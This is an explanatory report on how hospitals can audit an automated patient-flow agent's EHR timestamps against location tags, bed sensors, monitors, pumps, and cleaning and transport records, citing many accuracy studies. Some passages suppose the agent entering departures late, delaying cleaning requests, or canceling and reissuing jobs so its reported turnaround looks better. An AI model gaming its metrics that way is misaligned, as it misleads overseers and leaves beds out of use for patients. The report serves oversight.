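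The update rate limits how precisely a hospital can time a departure. If the hospital uses the last ping in the room as the departure time, that time will be early by half the interval between pings on average, and by almost the whole interval at worst. In *Using real-time location devices (RTLD) to quantify off-unit adult intensive care registrar workload*, Wi-Fi tags updated their positions every five minutes, which would make recorded departures two and a half minutes early on average. The Bluetooth gateways in Shalabi and Schiesari (2025), *Indoor Location Technology for Managing Elective Surgery Patients in Hospitals*, took readings every 20 seconds, which reduces the average error to 10 seconds. Either rate would reveal that an agent was entering departures 20 minutes late. Five minutes is too coarse for the ECAT measure, though, because a single minute can decide whether a visit passes.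 The disaster exercise in *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* sampled tags every half second, which is faster than timing a discharge requires.

Infrared with a radio link is probably the safest of these options for a hospital that mainly wants to know when patients leave their rooms. Ultra-wideband is a good alternative where patients spend a lot of time under blankets. A hospital that already has Bluetooth or Wi-Fi tags can still use them for moves between wards, where the distances are longer.

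### How close tags come to the true time

When a tag record and the EHR differ, a study needs a third record, usually from someone who watched the event, to find out which is wrong.

In an operating-room study that Vakili and colleagues cite, the times recorded by infrared tracking were 69 percent more accurate than manual records, but 15 percent of the tracking data were missing.

The Johns Hopkins test had a similar result. An investigator followed 112 patients over six days and recorded 252 events, such as entering an exam room or checking out. The infrared system captured 75.4 percent of them, and its times differed from the investigator's by an average of 20.9 seconds. Most of the missing events were at the front desk, where the system captured only 50.9 percent of events, compared with 94.4 percent elsewhere. The team discovered only after the test that the desk was high enough to block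 the infrared signal. Patients checked out at that desk, so the system had no record of when the visit ended for about half of them.

That system also produced six false detections, recording tags in exam rooms some distance from the return bin after patients had already dropped them there. Vakili and colleagues never found out why. If such a detection were used to check a flow agent's records, it would make a correct departure time look too early.

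*Accuracy of staff-initiated emergency department tracking system timestamps* (2008) gives the clearest comparison between keyed and automatic times. An observer noted 901 events in an emergency department. Staff had keyed in matching times for 686 of them, but sensor badges worn by staff had matching times for only 60, because of difficulties in carrying out the study. The medians were similar, at 1.8 minutes early for keyed times and 1.1 minutes early for badge times, but the keyed times varied far more. The middle half of the keyed times ran from 30.7 minutes early to 2.9 minutes late, a range of over half an hour. The middle half of the badge times ran from 1.3 to 0.9 minutes early, a range of 24 seconds.

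A hospital can measure a steady error of about a minute and subtract it, but it can't do that for keyed times that may be half an hour early or three minutes late. However, 60 matches out of 901 is a very small sample and may be unusually favorable, so the badge figures show what the technology can do when it works, not what a hospital should expect on an ordinary day. Vakili and colleagues cite a study of 23 US hospitals in which 35 percent had location systems with poor accuracy.

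### How often tags give the wrong room

A tag with an accurate clock can still record the wrong location. Newman-Casey and colleagues compared the Michigan system with direct observation and found that its raw data gave the right location for patients 65.0 percent of the time. They then applied a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers the most likely series of rooms from the readings and from how likely patients are to move from one room to another. A single reading from the next room during a long stay would require two unlikely moves in quick succession, so the model usually treats it as noise. The model raised accuracy to 80.6 percent for patients, and from 77.9 to 79.1 percent for staff.

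Even with the model, Musser and colleagues had to leave out one exam room because of persistent interference from the room beside it, and the readers detected nobody during some periods. The team also checked the system against EHR audit logs from the computers in each room. This is a weaker test than observation, because a doctor who talks to the patient before typing appears in the log some time after entering the room.

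In Uganda, only 13.0 percent of the raw journeys matched the expected ones. Choi and colleagues raised this to 73.1 percent by cleaning the data. They deleted room stays shorter than 60 seconds and any that followed a gap of 12 hours or more. They also merged the waiting, consultation, injection and doctor's rooms into one "assessment area", because the system couldn't reliably distinguish these neighboring rooms. Each room had only one gateway, and Choi and colleagues suggest adding more.

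The 73.1 percent figure measures agreement with the normal pathways that local staff described. Nobody followed the patients to see where they went, so it is not the share of locations that were correct. A correct record of a child taking an unusual route would count as an error, while an incorrect record would count as a match if the route looked normal. Merging four rooms also makes a match more likely.

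Both kinds of cleaning pull the record toward what usually happens. That is fine for finding a bottleneck, but auditors need the unusual cases. Suppose a flow agent records a transfer that never took place. If the cleaning software uses the ADT record to help locate patients, it may move the patient's tag data toward the false transfer and make the two records agree. A hospital should keep the agent's entries out of the cleaning software and check the raw pings for any case that matters.

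### How late the official record runs

Other studies treat tag readings as the standard and measure how far staff entries differ from them. Geers and colleagues found the largest difference, in a study of 1,181 patients who left a Midwestern emergency department in 2016 without being seen. Each patient wore a passive wristband. Staff recorded a departure when they noticed that the patient had gone, often because nobody answered when they called the patient's name. Their entries were later than the last tag reading for every patient, by a mean of 92 minutes and a median of 70. Patients waited an average of 98 minutes before leaving according to the tags, and 190 minutes according to the staff's entries.

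These figures assume that each patient left at the moment of her last reading, but nobody observed the departures. If a patient's arm or coat blocked the wristband for her last half hour in the waiting room, the last reading is half an hour too early and the staff's entry looks later than it was. If she took off the wristband and left it on a chair, the readings continued after she left, and the entry looks less late than it was. With antennas so close together, blocked wristbands seem unlikely to explain most of the 70-minute median, but the exact number shouldn't be treated as a measured error.

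It also shouldn't be applied to ordinary discharges, because staff are least likely to notice when patients walk out unseen. Kannry, Emro and colleagues (2007), in *Small-scale testing of RFID in a hospital setting*, come closer to the usual case. They tagged 86 inpatients on two units and found that the tags identified empty beds a mean of 25 minutes before the manual discharge record did, with a median of 9. They also report in the abstract that the tags were more than 20 minutes earlier in 67 percent of cases, which can't be right if the median was 9 minutes. It's safe to conclude that the manual record usually lagged, sometimes by a lot.

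In *Towards accurate and automatic emergency department workflow characterization*, von Wagner, Queck and colleagues (2024) computed five measures, including length of stay, for 1,149 emergency patients in Frankfurt. They found a "large gap" between length of stay calculated from the EHR alone and from the EHR combined with location tags. One likely reason is that administrative staff may close a patient's file some time after she has left, as *Length of stay as quality indicator in emergency departments*, a study of German registry data, warns. Several of the Frankfurt researchers worked for Philips, and one managed a location product there. Their combined record may well measure length of stay better, but a hospital checking an agent would need the tag times separately.

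In the São Paulo study that comes closest to checking an agent, Shalabi and Schiesari gave surgical patients Bluetooth beacons and had staff record each step of the visit in an app. They then used the beacons to check whether the patient was in the right place when staff made each entry. At reception, 75.6 percent of entries passed, as did 72.5 percent at nursing admission. Fewer passed at the other steps, and only 116 of 320 patients had a correct entry for the call to the operating room. A hospital could run almost the same test on a flow agent's entries. It would probably lose cases, though, because the study kept only patients with a complete, validated path, which left 320 of the 630 on the surgical schedule.

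People made the EHR entries in all of these studies. The tags should make the same errors in a hospital with a flow agent, because walls affect their signals in the same way whoever updates the EHR. The delays in the official record may differ, however. An agent doesn't get called away to another patient, so its entries could be much more punctual than a nurse's, or late in some regular way that no study of nurses would reveal.

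### Which milestones tags can time

Tags work best for long moves between clearly separate places. For the example patient, these are leaving the emergency department at 17:00, arriving on the ward at 17:15, and leaving the room at 12:20 on Thursday. A good system should time these events to within about a minute when it detects them at all. Someone still has to decide how long a tag must be gone before it counts as a departure, and patients sometimes leave their tags behind.

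Moves between neighboring rooms or within a room are less certain. A tag can show that a patient reached a two-bed room, but not which bed she is in unless the system can locate her to within about a meter. A tag on the bed frame tracks the bed rather than the patient, so it can record the bed's move to the operating room but not the patient's departure for home.

Tracking starts only when someone puts the tag on, so it can miss a patient's arrival. In São Paulo, 23 of the 320 patients didn't have an active beacon until they reached the preoperative unit, so their time at reception is missing. In an emergency department, a patient who queues for 20 minutes before being tagged at registration will have no pings for that time.

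Cleaning is even harder to record with tags. If cleaners wear badges, which they may object to, the pings can show that a cleaner was in the room from 13:10 to 13:55, but not that she cleaned the bed or that it was ready when she left.

Location tags don't record decisions, because nobody has to move when a doctor decides to admit a patient, when someone requests or assigns a bed, or when a doctor orders a discharge. For boarding time, tags can confirm that the patient left the emergency department at 17:00, but not whether boarding should be counted from 12:50 or 13:05. For bed turnaround, they can confirm the start at 12:20, but the hospital needs another source to know when the bed was ready.

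## Using bed sensors, monitors and infusion pumps as evidence of presence

Bed sensors, bedside monitors and infusion pumps respond to the patient's body or treatment, so they can help show when a patient has left a location tag behind. They can also show which bed in a shared room is in use. But hospitals bought these devices to prevent falls, raise alarms and deliver drugs. None of them logs an admission or a discharge, so someone has to infer that the patient was there from a weight, a pulse or a running pump.

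### Weight and movement in a bed

The simplest bed sensor is a scale. *Unobtrusive Bed Monitor State of the Art* describes hospital beds with a load cell at each corner. Each cell turns force into an electrical signal, and adding up the four readings gives the weight on the bed, ideally to within 100 grams.

Weight alone can't distinguish a patient from a pile of luggage. But a living person breathes and shifts position, so her weight signal is never quite steady. *Active In-Database Processing to Support Ambient Assisted Living Systems* gives a rule that makes use of this. The load cell takes 80 readings a second, and the software looks at the last 40. It calculates their median, m, and their standard deviation, σ, which measures how much they vary. It records somebody in the bed only if

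m ≥ the weight threshold, and σ ≥ the movement threshold.

Suppose bed-sensor software records a patient as present when the load is at least 30 kilograms and varies by at least 20 grams, both invented thresholds. A 70-kilogram patient whose signal varies by 60 grams counts as present. A 35-kilogram crate of equipment doesn't, because its signal hardly varies. A cleaner who kneels on the mattress meets both thresholds and is wrongly recorded as a patient.

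Pressure pads go under the sheet and mostly serve as fall alarms. In *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device*, Subermaniam, Welfred and colleagues (2017) tried one with 31 patients on a geriatric ward in Malaysia. Over 328 patient-days, 38 of its 119 alarms were false. Two of the true alarms went off because nurses were moving the patient. The study reports that the pad caught every exit, but the nurses were logging alarms, so an exit that set off no alarm could easily have gone unrecorded. In *Using a Medical Intranet of Things System to Prevent Bed Falls*, Balaguera (2017) found that 260 of 419 alerts (62.1 percent) on a Massachusetts ward were real attempts to leave the bed. Nurses said that false alerts came from patients who rolled toward the edge or were getting back in.

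An alarm time is also a poor departure time, because the Massachusetts system is meant to warn nurses before the patient is out of bed. A hospital that wants to check a flow agent should ask for the continuous record of whether the bed was occupied, not just the list of alarms. That record may be hard to get. *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* describes a ceiling radar that sends its data to the maker's cloud, where a neural network classifies movements as bed exits. Nurses can label an alarm as false on their phones. The hospital should keep the original alarm as well as the label, because the label is another human entry.

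### A radar pilot and its exclusions

Kulhánek, Hošková and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Bed-Occupancy With a tina.care Bed Sensor*, measured continuous occupancy, which few other studies have done. They mounted a small radar a little over a meter above the bed, usually on the wall behind the head. Observers watched 32 patients and volunteers in a Czech hospital and at home, in 53 sessions of 20 to 60 minutes. The researchers compared the observers' notes with the sensor's output for each 10-second interval. The sensor correctly identified 99 percent of in-bed time (sensitivity) and 89 percent of out-of-bed time (specificity).

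The sensor's maker paid for the study and employed two of its four authors. The comparison excluded any time when someone, such as a staff member making the bed, was near an empty bed. This is reasonable for a device meant to watch patients who are alone, but it removes some of the most important minutes for measuring bed turnaround, because a cleaner spends much of that interval beside an empty bed. The comparison also excluded patients sitting on the edge of the bed, which many do just before they leave.

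Even without these difficult cases, a specificity of 89 percent means that the sensor reported an empty bed as occupied 11 percent of the time. Over the example patient's 95-minute turnaround, that would be about 10 minutes. Some of the error would probably fall at the start, since the software waits before reporting an exit to avoid false alarms. A hospital could ask the maker how long the wait is and subtract it. The pilot doesn't provide that correction because the observers saw too few entries and exits to report how accurately the sensor timed them.

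Changing the sensor's threshold doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers raised it, specificity reached 97 percent but sensitivity fell to 56 percent, so the sensor would have missed a patient in bed almost half the time. Results were also slightly worse in the hospital than at home, because staff sometimes moved the beds and left the wall sensors pointing the wrong way.

Sensors under the mattress move with the bed but can fail to record a patient getting out. In *Real-time unobtrusive sleep monitoring of in-patients with affective disorders* (2023), one patient's recorded stays in bed averaged more than 35 hours. Few people stay in bed that long without a break, so the sensor probably missed some exits. The researchers also found discrepancies between two ways of downloading data from the same devices. A hospital should compare the available download methods before relying on one.

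### Vital signs on a monitor

A bedside monitor stores readings such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, usually from electrodes on the chest and a clip on the finger. The first and last plausible pulse readings from a room suggest when staff connected and disconnected a patient. The patient normally enters the room some time before the first reading and leaves some time after the last.

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2005), in *An algorithm for processing vital sign monitoring data*, tested how well vital sign data show when an operating room is in use. They worked in a trauma center with six operating rooms. Monitors there could show no vital signs for a patient in the room while staff were still connecting her, and could show false vital signs in an empty room when staff handled the sensors. The team developed its algorithm on a week of data from 122 cases and tested it on another week with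 98 cases. Surveillance video supplied the true entry and exit times.

The algorithm used oxygen saturation, the electrocardiogram and temperature to detect whether a room was occupied. It correctly identified an occupied room 96 percent of the time and an empty one more than 99 percent of the time. Its entry times were accurate to within 4.9 minutes and its exit times to within 2.8 minutes, which was no better than the times staff wrote in the operating-room record.

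Staff records also contain errors. *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering* (Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which observers watched nurses chart operations at a Wisconsin children's hospital in 2023. Times more than 60 seconds off counted as wrong, and 13.9 percent of room entries and 20.3 percent of exits were wrong by that standard. Across all the events studied, the error rate was 1.3 percent when nurses charted immediately and 38.4 percent when they waited more than 20 minutes. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Xiao's averages in minutes. Still, most of the nurses' times were accurate to within 60 seconds, so a hospital shouldn't assume that monitor times would be more accurate.

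A monitor is useful for checking a flow agent because their errors have different causes. A nurse's late charting or an agent's batched updates don't affect when the finger clip comes off. With an error of about three minutes, the monitor can also reveal a departure entered 20 minutes late.

Operating rooms are an easy case, however, because almost every patient there is on a monitor until shortly before she leaves. On an ordinary ward, many patients have no continuous monitoring, and a nurse may disconnect the others hours before they go home. Monitors are therefore likely to be most useful in operating rooms, intensive care and the monitored bays of an emergency department. For the example patient, a monitor could help confirm that she left the emergency department at about 17:00 on Monday, but might provide no evidence of Thursday's discharge.

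Extra sensors can cover the minutes before staff connect the monitor. In *An intelligent hospital operating room to improve patient health care*, Garbey, Joerger and colleagues (2015) tested pressure strips and cameras in two operating rooms in Houston over 281 cases. Strips on the doorsteps and operating tables recorded when a bed crossed the doorstep and when the patient's weight moved onto the table. A small camera pointed at each ventilator's bellows recorded when the ventilator started and stopped. The team called the system accurate but gave no error rate against an observer. The same hospital now uses cameras with AI to time such events, according to Houston Methodist's *ambient intelligence leveraging computer vision technology to improve or efficiency*.

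### Which room the signals came from

Monitors are better evidence of where a patient was than of exactly when the patient arrived. Epstein, Dexter and Piotrowski (2008), in *Automated correction of room location errors in anesthesia information management systems*, studied 45,459 cases at one hospital. Its anesthesia software collected vital signs through workstations at known locations. Staff often moved an operation to another room without updating the listed location, so the researchers assigned each patient to the room whose workstation had recorded most of the patient's oxygen readings.

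When an operation moved to another room, staff sometimes failed to update its location before anesthesia. Training reduced such failures from 9.3 percent to 2.0 percent of moved operations. The anesthesia software still listed the wrong room in 4.1 percent of all cases. Identifying the room by the workstation that sent the vital signs cut these errors to less than 0.1 percent.

The very low figure needs some caution because nobody watched where the patients went. The study took the workstation's location as the truth and then used the workstation to correct the record, so the corrected record was almost bound to match the standard. The result is still convincing because an oxygen reading from a fixed workstation has to come from somebody nearby. The weak point is the list of which device is in which room. If a technician swaps a broken monitor and doesn't update the list, every reading from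 the replacement will be assigned to the wrong place.

In *Incorrectly Charted Operating Rooms, With Resulting Overlapping Times, Corrected Using Meta-Data*, Dexter, Pomeroy and colleagues (2025) worked out the actual room for every case by combining the monitors' data with technicians' handwritten or typed logs of replacement monitors. Staff had charted the wrong room for only 18 of 56,044 cases (0.03 percent) in three large surgical suites, but for 846 of 2,123 (40 percent) in the obstetric suite.

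The usual way to look for wrongly recorded rooms takes much less work. Software searches for two operations listed in the same room at the same time, which is impossible if both entries are right. That search was not enough in the obstetric suite, where operations seldom overlapped. For example, a cesarean might take place in room 2 from 9:00 to 10:00 but be charted under room 1. If the next operation really is in room 1, from 11:00 to 12:00, the two listings don't overlap and the software finds nothing. In a busy surgical suite, another patient would probably have been in room 1 at 9:00, and the search would have caught the mistake.

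Overlap checks can miss errors even in busy suites. Epstein and colleagues found that overlaps suggested an error rate of 0.4 percent in the nurses' operating-room records when the actual rate was 1.0 percent. Overlap checks also can't flag a record with no location, and 101 of the 562 patients in *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* had no operating room on record.

Dexter and colleagues recommend checking each suite separately. The combined error rate for their four suites was about 1.5 percent (864 errors in 58,167 cases), even though one suite was wrong two times in five.

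People made all of these entries, so the 40 percent figure doesn't measure how often a flow agent would choose the wrong bed. But the overlap check has the same weakness with agents. Bed-management software may block the agent from putting two patients in one bed, which prevents the errors that an overlap check could find. If the agent records a patient in the wrong bed and that bed is empty, the board still looks consistent, but a monitor or bed sensor can show that she is somewhere else.

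### What an infusion pump logs

A modern infusion pump logs when a nurse starts it, when it pauses, raises an alarm or restarts, and when the infusion is complete. In *Uncovering Discrepancies in IV Vancomycin Infusion Records*, Tung, DeLaurentis and Yih (2022) compared these logs with the EHR at a US children's hospital in 2016. Of 1,858 infusions of the antibiotic vancomycin, 19.1 percent had start times that differed between the two records by more than 10 minutes. The median difference was 3 minutes, but the largest was more than 3 hours.

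The EHR time usually records when the nurse scans the drug's label, while the pump time records when the nurse presses start. In between, the nurse may have to program the pump or deal with something else. The pump started more than 10 minutes after the charted time in 17 percent of infusions and more than 10 minutes before it in 2 percent. The study included only infusions that the researchers could match across the two systems, partly by how close their times were, so it may have missed some of the worst errors.

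Charted times may be more accurate at other hospitals. In *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin in clinical practice*, observers on two wards found that 128 of 143 charted dose times were within 15 minutes of the actual time. The nurses knew that researchers were watching them, but not that the researchers were checking the charting.

The most useful entry in an infusion pump's log for showing presence is the start of an infusion. A nurse has to be at the pump to press the button, and would rarely do so without a patient attached. A running pump is also good evidence that the patient is connected, but not that the patient is in their room, since they can take the pump with them on a wheeled pole.

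A paused infusion is very weak evidence that a patient has left, because the patient is normally still there. Waterson and Bedner (2019) studied the logs of 1,183 European pumps in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times*. The two researchers, who both worked for the pumps' manufacturer, found an average of 1.39 alarms per infusion across whole hospitals and 4.50 in critical care. According to a separate study protocol, *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms*, most alarms stop the infusion, or keep it from starting, until a clinician deals with the cause. At the children's hospital, fewer than 3 percent of the interruptions lasted more than 20 minutes.

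The end of an infusion is no better a sign of departure, because a patient can stay for days after her last dose. Pump records are therefore more useful for contradicting an entry than for timing a milestone. If a flow agent records that a patient left at 12:20 and a nurse starts an infusion for her at 12:35, the departure time is probably wrong, unless the hospital has linked the pump to the wrong patient. If no infusion starts after 12:20, that is almost no evidence that the departure time is right.

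### When the EHR programs the pump

The pumps in the vancomycin study had no connection to the EHR, which made the two records separate. Many newer installations connect them in both directions. Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023), in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, describe how this works at Parkview Health, a group of 11 hospitals in the American Midwest:

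1. A nurse scans a barcode, and the EHR sends the doctor's order to the pump.
2. The pump displays the drug, dose and rate, and the nurse checks and accepts them.
3. While the infusion runs, the pump sends its data back to the EHR with times attached.
4. The nurse reviews the data and accepts them into the chart.

This arrangement reduces programming errors and typing. In *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes*, a manager at another US hospital says nurses just click to accept what the EHR has sent.

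It also makes the pump less independent, just as a location system becomes less independent when it fills in the EHR. The drug, dose and planned duration in the pump's log are copies of the order, and the charted times may be copies of the pump's. A nurse still has to start the infusion, so the start time in the pump's log remains good evidence. A flow agent shouldn't be able to order drugs, but the hospital should check whether the agent's entries can affect which patient the EHR links to a pump.

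A fault in one system can also spread to the other. At Parkview, upgrades to the EHR and pharmacy software stopped orders from filling in the pumps' rate field. Failures rose from 80 or 90 over two months to more than 900 in two weeks, and staff found the cause only after pump reports showed the increase. The hospitals don't use the connection in operating areas or during resuscitation and emergency transport, so pump and chart remain more separate there.

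A charted time can be derived from a monitor's recording, in which case the two are not independent. Goodwin (2026), in *The Metrology Atlas*, examined VitalDB, an open collection of recordings from 6,388 surgical patients in Seoul. In 537 cases, or 8.4 percent, the charted end of the operation was a filled-in value 10 minutes before the end of the device recording. If two sources differ by the same number of minutes in many cases, as they would here, a hospital should suspect copying before it treats either source as accurate.

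### False signals and how to read them

The table below gives typical readings in situations that could mislead someone checking a flow agent.

| Situation | Bed sensor | Bedside monitor | Infusion pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient goes to the toilet | Empty | Usually loses the signal | Often keeps running on its pole |
| Patient goes to imaging on a trolley | Empty | Loses the signal, unless a portable monitor takes over | Often keeps running |
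| Patient goes to imaging in her own bed | Occupied if the sensor is in the bed, empty if it is on the wall | Same as on a trolley | Often keeps running |
| Patient has left, but the monitor is still on | Empty | Connected, without a believable pulse | Off |
| Staff handle the monitor's sensors | No change | Brief false readings | No change |
| Cleaner leans or kneels on the bed | May show occupied | No signal | Off |
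| Patient waits in a chair to go home | Empty | Usually off | Usually off |

Comparing devices resolves some of these cases. If the bed is empty but the pump is still running, the patient has probably gone to the toilet or to imaging. If the bed reads as occupied for three minutes during cleaning and no vital signs appear, a cleaner probably triggered the sensor. A monitor can stay connected after the patient leaves, so the hospital has to check for a plausible pulse. A wearable monitor can also continue recording on somebody else. Huang, Chen and Clark (2024), in *Using a Quality-Controlled Dataset From ViSi Mobile Monitoring for Analyzing Posture Patterns*, found data recorded after some patients had been discharged and suspected that staff had sometimes given a recharged device to another patient without changing the patient number.

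The patient waiting in a chair is harder, because all three devices suggest that she has gone. Here is how the example patient's last morning might look, with invented device times:

| Time on Thursday | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:40 | Last infusion ends | Pump |
| 11:15 | Last pulse reading | Monitor |
| 11:48 | Bed becomes empty | Bed sensor |
| 12:20 | Tag leaves the room | Location system |
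| 12:40 | Patient recorded as having left | Flow agent |
| 13:20 to 13:23 | Bed appears occupied | Bed sensor |

The agent's entry is 52 minutes late by the bed sensor but 20 minutes late by the tag. The tag gives the correct delay, because the patient got dressed and sat in a chair for half an hour after getting out of bed. Even if the agent had correctly entered 12:20, the entry would have looked 32 minutes late by the bed sensor.

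The same readings could come from a patient who went home at 11:48 and left her tag on the table, where it stayed until a nurse took it away at 12:20. An empty bed is a reason to question the tag, but it doesn't show whether the patient was in the chair. To find out, the hospital needs evidence from outside the room, such as the porter's record of collecting her.

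## Using cleaning and transport records that start from the agent's request

A porter who collects a patient knows that she hadn't already gone home, and the porter's phone taps go into the job's dispatch record. But a flow agent may have opened that job, so the hospital has to separate the times that came from the agent from those that came from the porter.

### A transport job

Here is how the job might look for the patient with the broken hip, with invented times:

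| Stage | Time on Thursday | Who or what produces the time |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 12:02 | Flow agent |
| Assignment | 12:03 | Dispatch software |
| Acceptance | 12:06 | Porter |
| Arrival at the room | 12:16 | Porter, or a scan at the door |
| Start of the move | 12:20 | Porter |
| Completion at the hospital entrance | 12:29 | Porter |

If the porter pressed "start" when setting off, the patient was still in her room at 12:20, and the bed had been empty since 11:48 because she was in the chair. The agent had no part in pressing "start", but it requested the job, set its opening time and urgency, and could have canceled it.

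The assignment time is harder to attribute. *Evaluation of an intelligent inpatient transportation system in a large tertiary hospital* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software at Quzhou Hospital in China that picks a porter by urgency, workload, qualifications and route, although porters can also claim jobs themselves. If an agent sets the urgency, it also has some influence over the assignment time. In *How to Manage Red Alert in Emergency and Disaster Unit*, a coordinator with a walkie-talkie sometimes gave the London porters their jobs, ignoring the software's choice. Finding a free porter took 5.4 minutes on average, and the walk to the patient took another 4.0.

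Workers can also turn a job down. Northern Light Health's *CapMan Mobile Device Tasks*, a staff guide from a hospital group in Maine, instructs workers to accept each job or reject it with a reason, and to update accepted jobs when they arrive. The hospital should keep records of the rejections and their reasons, because they explain delays that might otherwise look like the agent's fault.

### A cleaning job

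Now take another invented patient, who leaves her room at 14:21. The agent requests cleaning at 14:46.

| Stage | Time | Who or what produces the time |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 14:46 | Flow agent |
| Assignment | 14:47 | Dispatch software |
| Acceptance | 14:49 | Cleaner |
| Arrival at the room | 14:55 | Cleaner, or a scan at the door |
| Start of cleaning | 14:57 | Cleaner |
| Completion | 15:32 | Cleaner |
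| Inspection, bed ready | 15:40 | Supervisor |

Her departure isn't in the table because nothing in the cleaning record marks it.

An agent may be able to open a cleaning job without access to the cleaning software. *Powering Excellence Using Epic’s Rover Solution to Improve EVS Productivity* (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 2021) reports that the EHR there generates a cleaning request after each discharge. A flowchart from Niagara Health (2024), a hospital group in Ontario, also shows software creating the job and sending it to a cleaner's phone. If an agent enters a discharge late in such a hospital, the cleaning record also starts late.

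*Integrating Patient‐Centered Perioperative Care Continuum Digital Closed‐Loop Management With Overall Every Control* describes a hospital where the anesthesiologist's click on "End of Anesthesia" alerts the operating room cleaners. This click is a more independent starting point than a flow agent's request because the agent plays no part in it. However, it doesn't record when the patient leaves, since the patient is still in the room when the anesthesiologist clicks.

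Hospitals also differ in what counts as the end of a cleaning job. Before pressing "complete", cleaners at Niagara Health sometimes have to wait for ward staff to restock and check the room. *EVS Throughput Improvement* (Ghrayeb, Field and Volle, 2019) found that at Kishwaukee Hospital in Illinois, a room is marked as clean when the cleaner checks out by phone. In the example, the bed would count as ready at 15:32 under Kishwaukee's rule and at 15:40 under a rule that requires an inspection.

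### Starting the interval at the departure

The bed in the example is ready at 15:40. Its turnaround is 54 minutes measured from the agent's request for a cleaner and 79 minutes measured from the patient's departure. The first figure leaves out the 25 minutes between the departure and the request.

Suppose every cleaner was busy until 14:46. An agent that requested cleaning as soon as the patient left would have had to wait for one, and the bed would still have been ready at 15:40. A better agent might have booked a cleaner at 14:06 to arrive as the patient left. Inspection comes 45 minutes after the cleaner arrives, so the bed would have been ready at 15:06.

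| Request sent | Bed ready | Turnaround from request | Turnaround from departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:06 | 15:06 | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 14:21 | 15:40 | 79 minutes | 79 minutes |
| 14:46 | 15:40 | 54 minutes | 79 minutes |

When time is measured from the request, the agent that waited 25 minutes to make it scores best, even though another agent had the bed ready 34 minutes sooner.

Some hospitals measure cleaning turnaround from the request. *Accelerating Care*, by Revis, Alousi and colleagues, describes a project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas that measured from receipt of a cleaning request until the room was cleaned, inspected and released. The monthly average fell from 115 minutes to 68 after the center moved 12 cleaners from night shifts to the busiest discharge hours, introduced automatic assignment and gave staff phones and tablets. This measure is fair to a cleaning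 department, which can't clean a room before it hears about it, and there is no sign that anyone delayed a request. It would be a poor way to judge a flow agent, because the agent decides when to send the request.

Kishwaukee Hospital also measured time from when the cleaning department received notice. In late 2018, it took an average of 126 minutes for the software to assign a cleaner, 15 more for cleaning to start, and 40 for the cleaning itself. This 181-minute total excludes any delay before the notice. Ghrayeb and colleagues noted that such a delay could occur because a nurse might walk a discharged patient to the exit before coming back to enter the discharge.

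The written definition of a measure can also differ from the data field used to calculate it. In *The Culture Advantage*, Mwizerwa and Riley state that turnaround at the University of Utah's hospital starts when the patient leaves. But they measured it in bed-tracking software, where the departure appears as a "dirty" status. If someone sets that status late, the recorded turnaround is too short. The hospital's recorded average was nearly two hours, including 78 minutes waiting for a cleaner, and the true wait may have been longer.

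Waiting can take up most of the time a bed is out of use. *Assessment of cleaning and disinfection of Intensive Care Unit beds* reports that in an intensive care unit in Rio de Janeiro, releasing a bed took an average of 3 hours 10 minutes, while cleaning it took between 22 and 56 minutes. An agent that can leave part of the wait out of the record could therefore improve its figures far more that way than by having beds cleaned faster.

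Hospitals can fix this by measuring turnaround from an independent departure event, such as one derived from location tags. It also helps to report the time before the request separately from the time after it. In the example, the agent is responsible for the 25 minutes from departure to request, and the 54 minutes from request to bed ready depend mostly on the cleaners.

### Canceled and reissued jobs

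An agent can get the same 54 minutes by requesting a cleaner promptly at 14:21, then canceling the job at 14:46 and opening a new one. If the hospital's report drops canceled jobs, it omits the first 25 minutes. If this happens in one job out of five, the average reported turnaround falls by 5 minutes (0.2 × 25), although no bed is ready any sooner.

Canceling and reissuing a job is an ordinary way to correct it. At Singapore General Hospital, where transport controllers handle about 2,400 jobs a day, ward staff who needed to change a job's details used to phone a controller, who canceled the job and created a new one. Quek, Tay and Mindanao (2022), in *Enhancing ePorter Functions to Improve User Experience*, describe how the hospital let ward staff cancel and reissue jobs themselves from August 2021, which cut the time for a cancellation from 3.5 minutes to half a minute. But no second person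 now sees the cancellation, so an agent with the same permissions as a ward nurse could reset a job's start time without anyone else being involved.

Some cleaning is recorded only as a canceled job. Northern Light Health's *CapMan EMMC Periop Process* tells staff who clean a surgical bay themselves to cancel the request and then set the bay to available, so the record has no completed job for that cleaning. The guide also warns that the cleaning manager's figures will be skewed if surgical staff assign a cleaner by hand.

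The hospital should therefore keep every job, including canceled ones, with its original number, the reason for any cancellation and the account that made each change. It can then group all the jobs for one bed between a departure and the next arrival, and count the cleaners' time from the earliest request. A messaging system may hold a second copy of the evidence. Vocera's *EVS user experience*, which covers voice-operated devices for cleaners, describes how a cancellation in the EHR sends the cleaner a message and stops any reminders.

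It matters which account marks a job complete, too. According to SUNY Downstate's *Bed Turnover Worklist*, a guide to that New York hospital's cleaning software, anyone working from the main list can edit, delay, complete or cancel a job, so a completion there may come from someone who has never been in the room. If an agent has access to such a list, the hospital should count only completions from a cleaner's own account.

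### Discharges that cleaners notice first

Dispatch records can also show that the official record is late, for example when a cleaner or porter finds an empty room that the ADT record still lists as occupied. Jourdan (2017), in *New Report Helps Hospitals Identify the Source of Discharge Delays*, describes bed-management software called BedWatch that lists these cases. It keeps two "dirty" times for each bed, one when a cleaner, porter or supervisor reports the bed as dirty and one when the discharge message arrives from the ADT system. The report gives the gap between them for each unit and names the person who found the bed.

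For the patient with the broken hip, suppose a cleaner passes at 12:31, sees the empty room and marks the bed as dirty. The agent records the departure at 12:40. The 9-minute gap is the minimum delay, because the patient must have left before the cleaner looked. She had actually been gone for 20 minutes. The list also omits any late entry that nobody noticed in time, so it can show that some entries were late but not the average delay.

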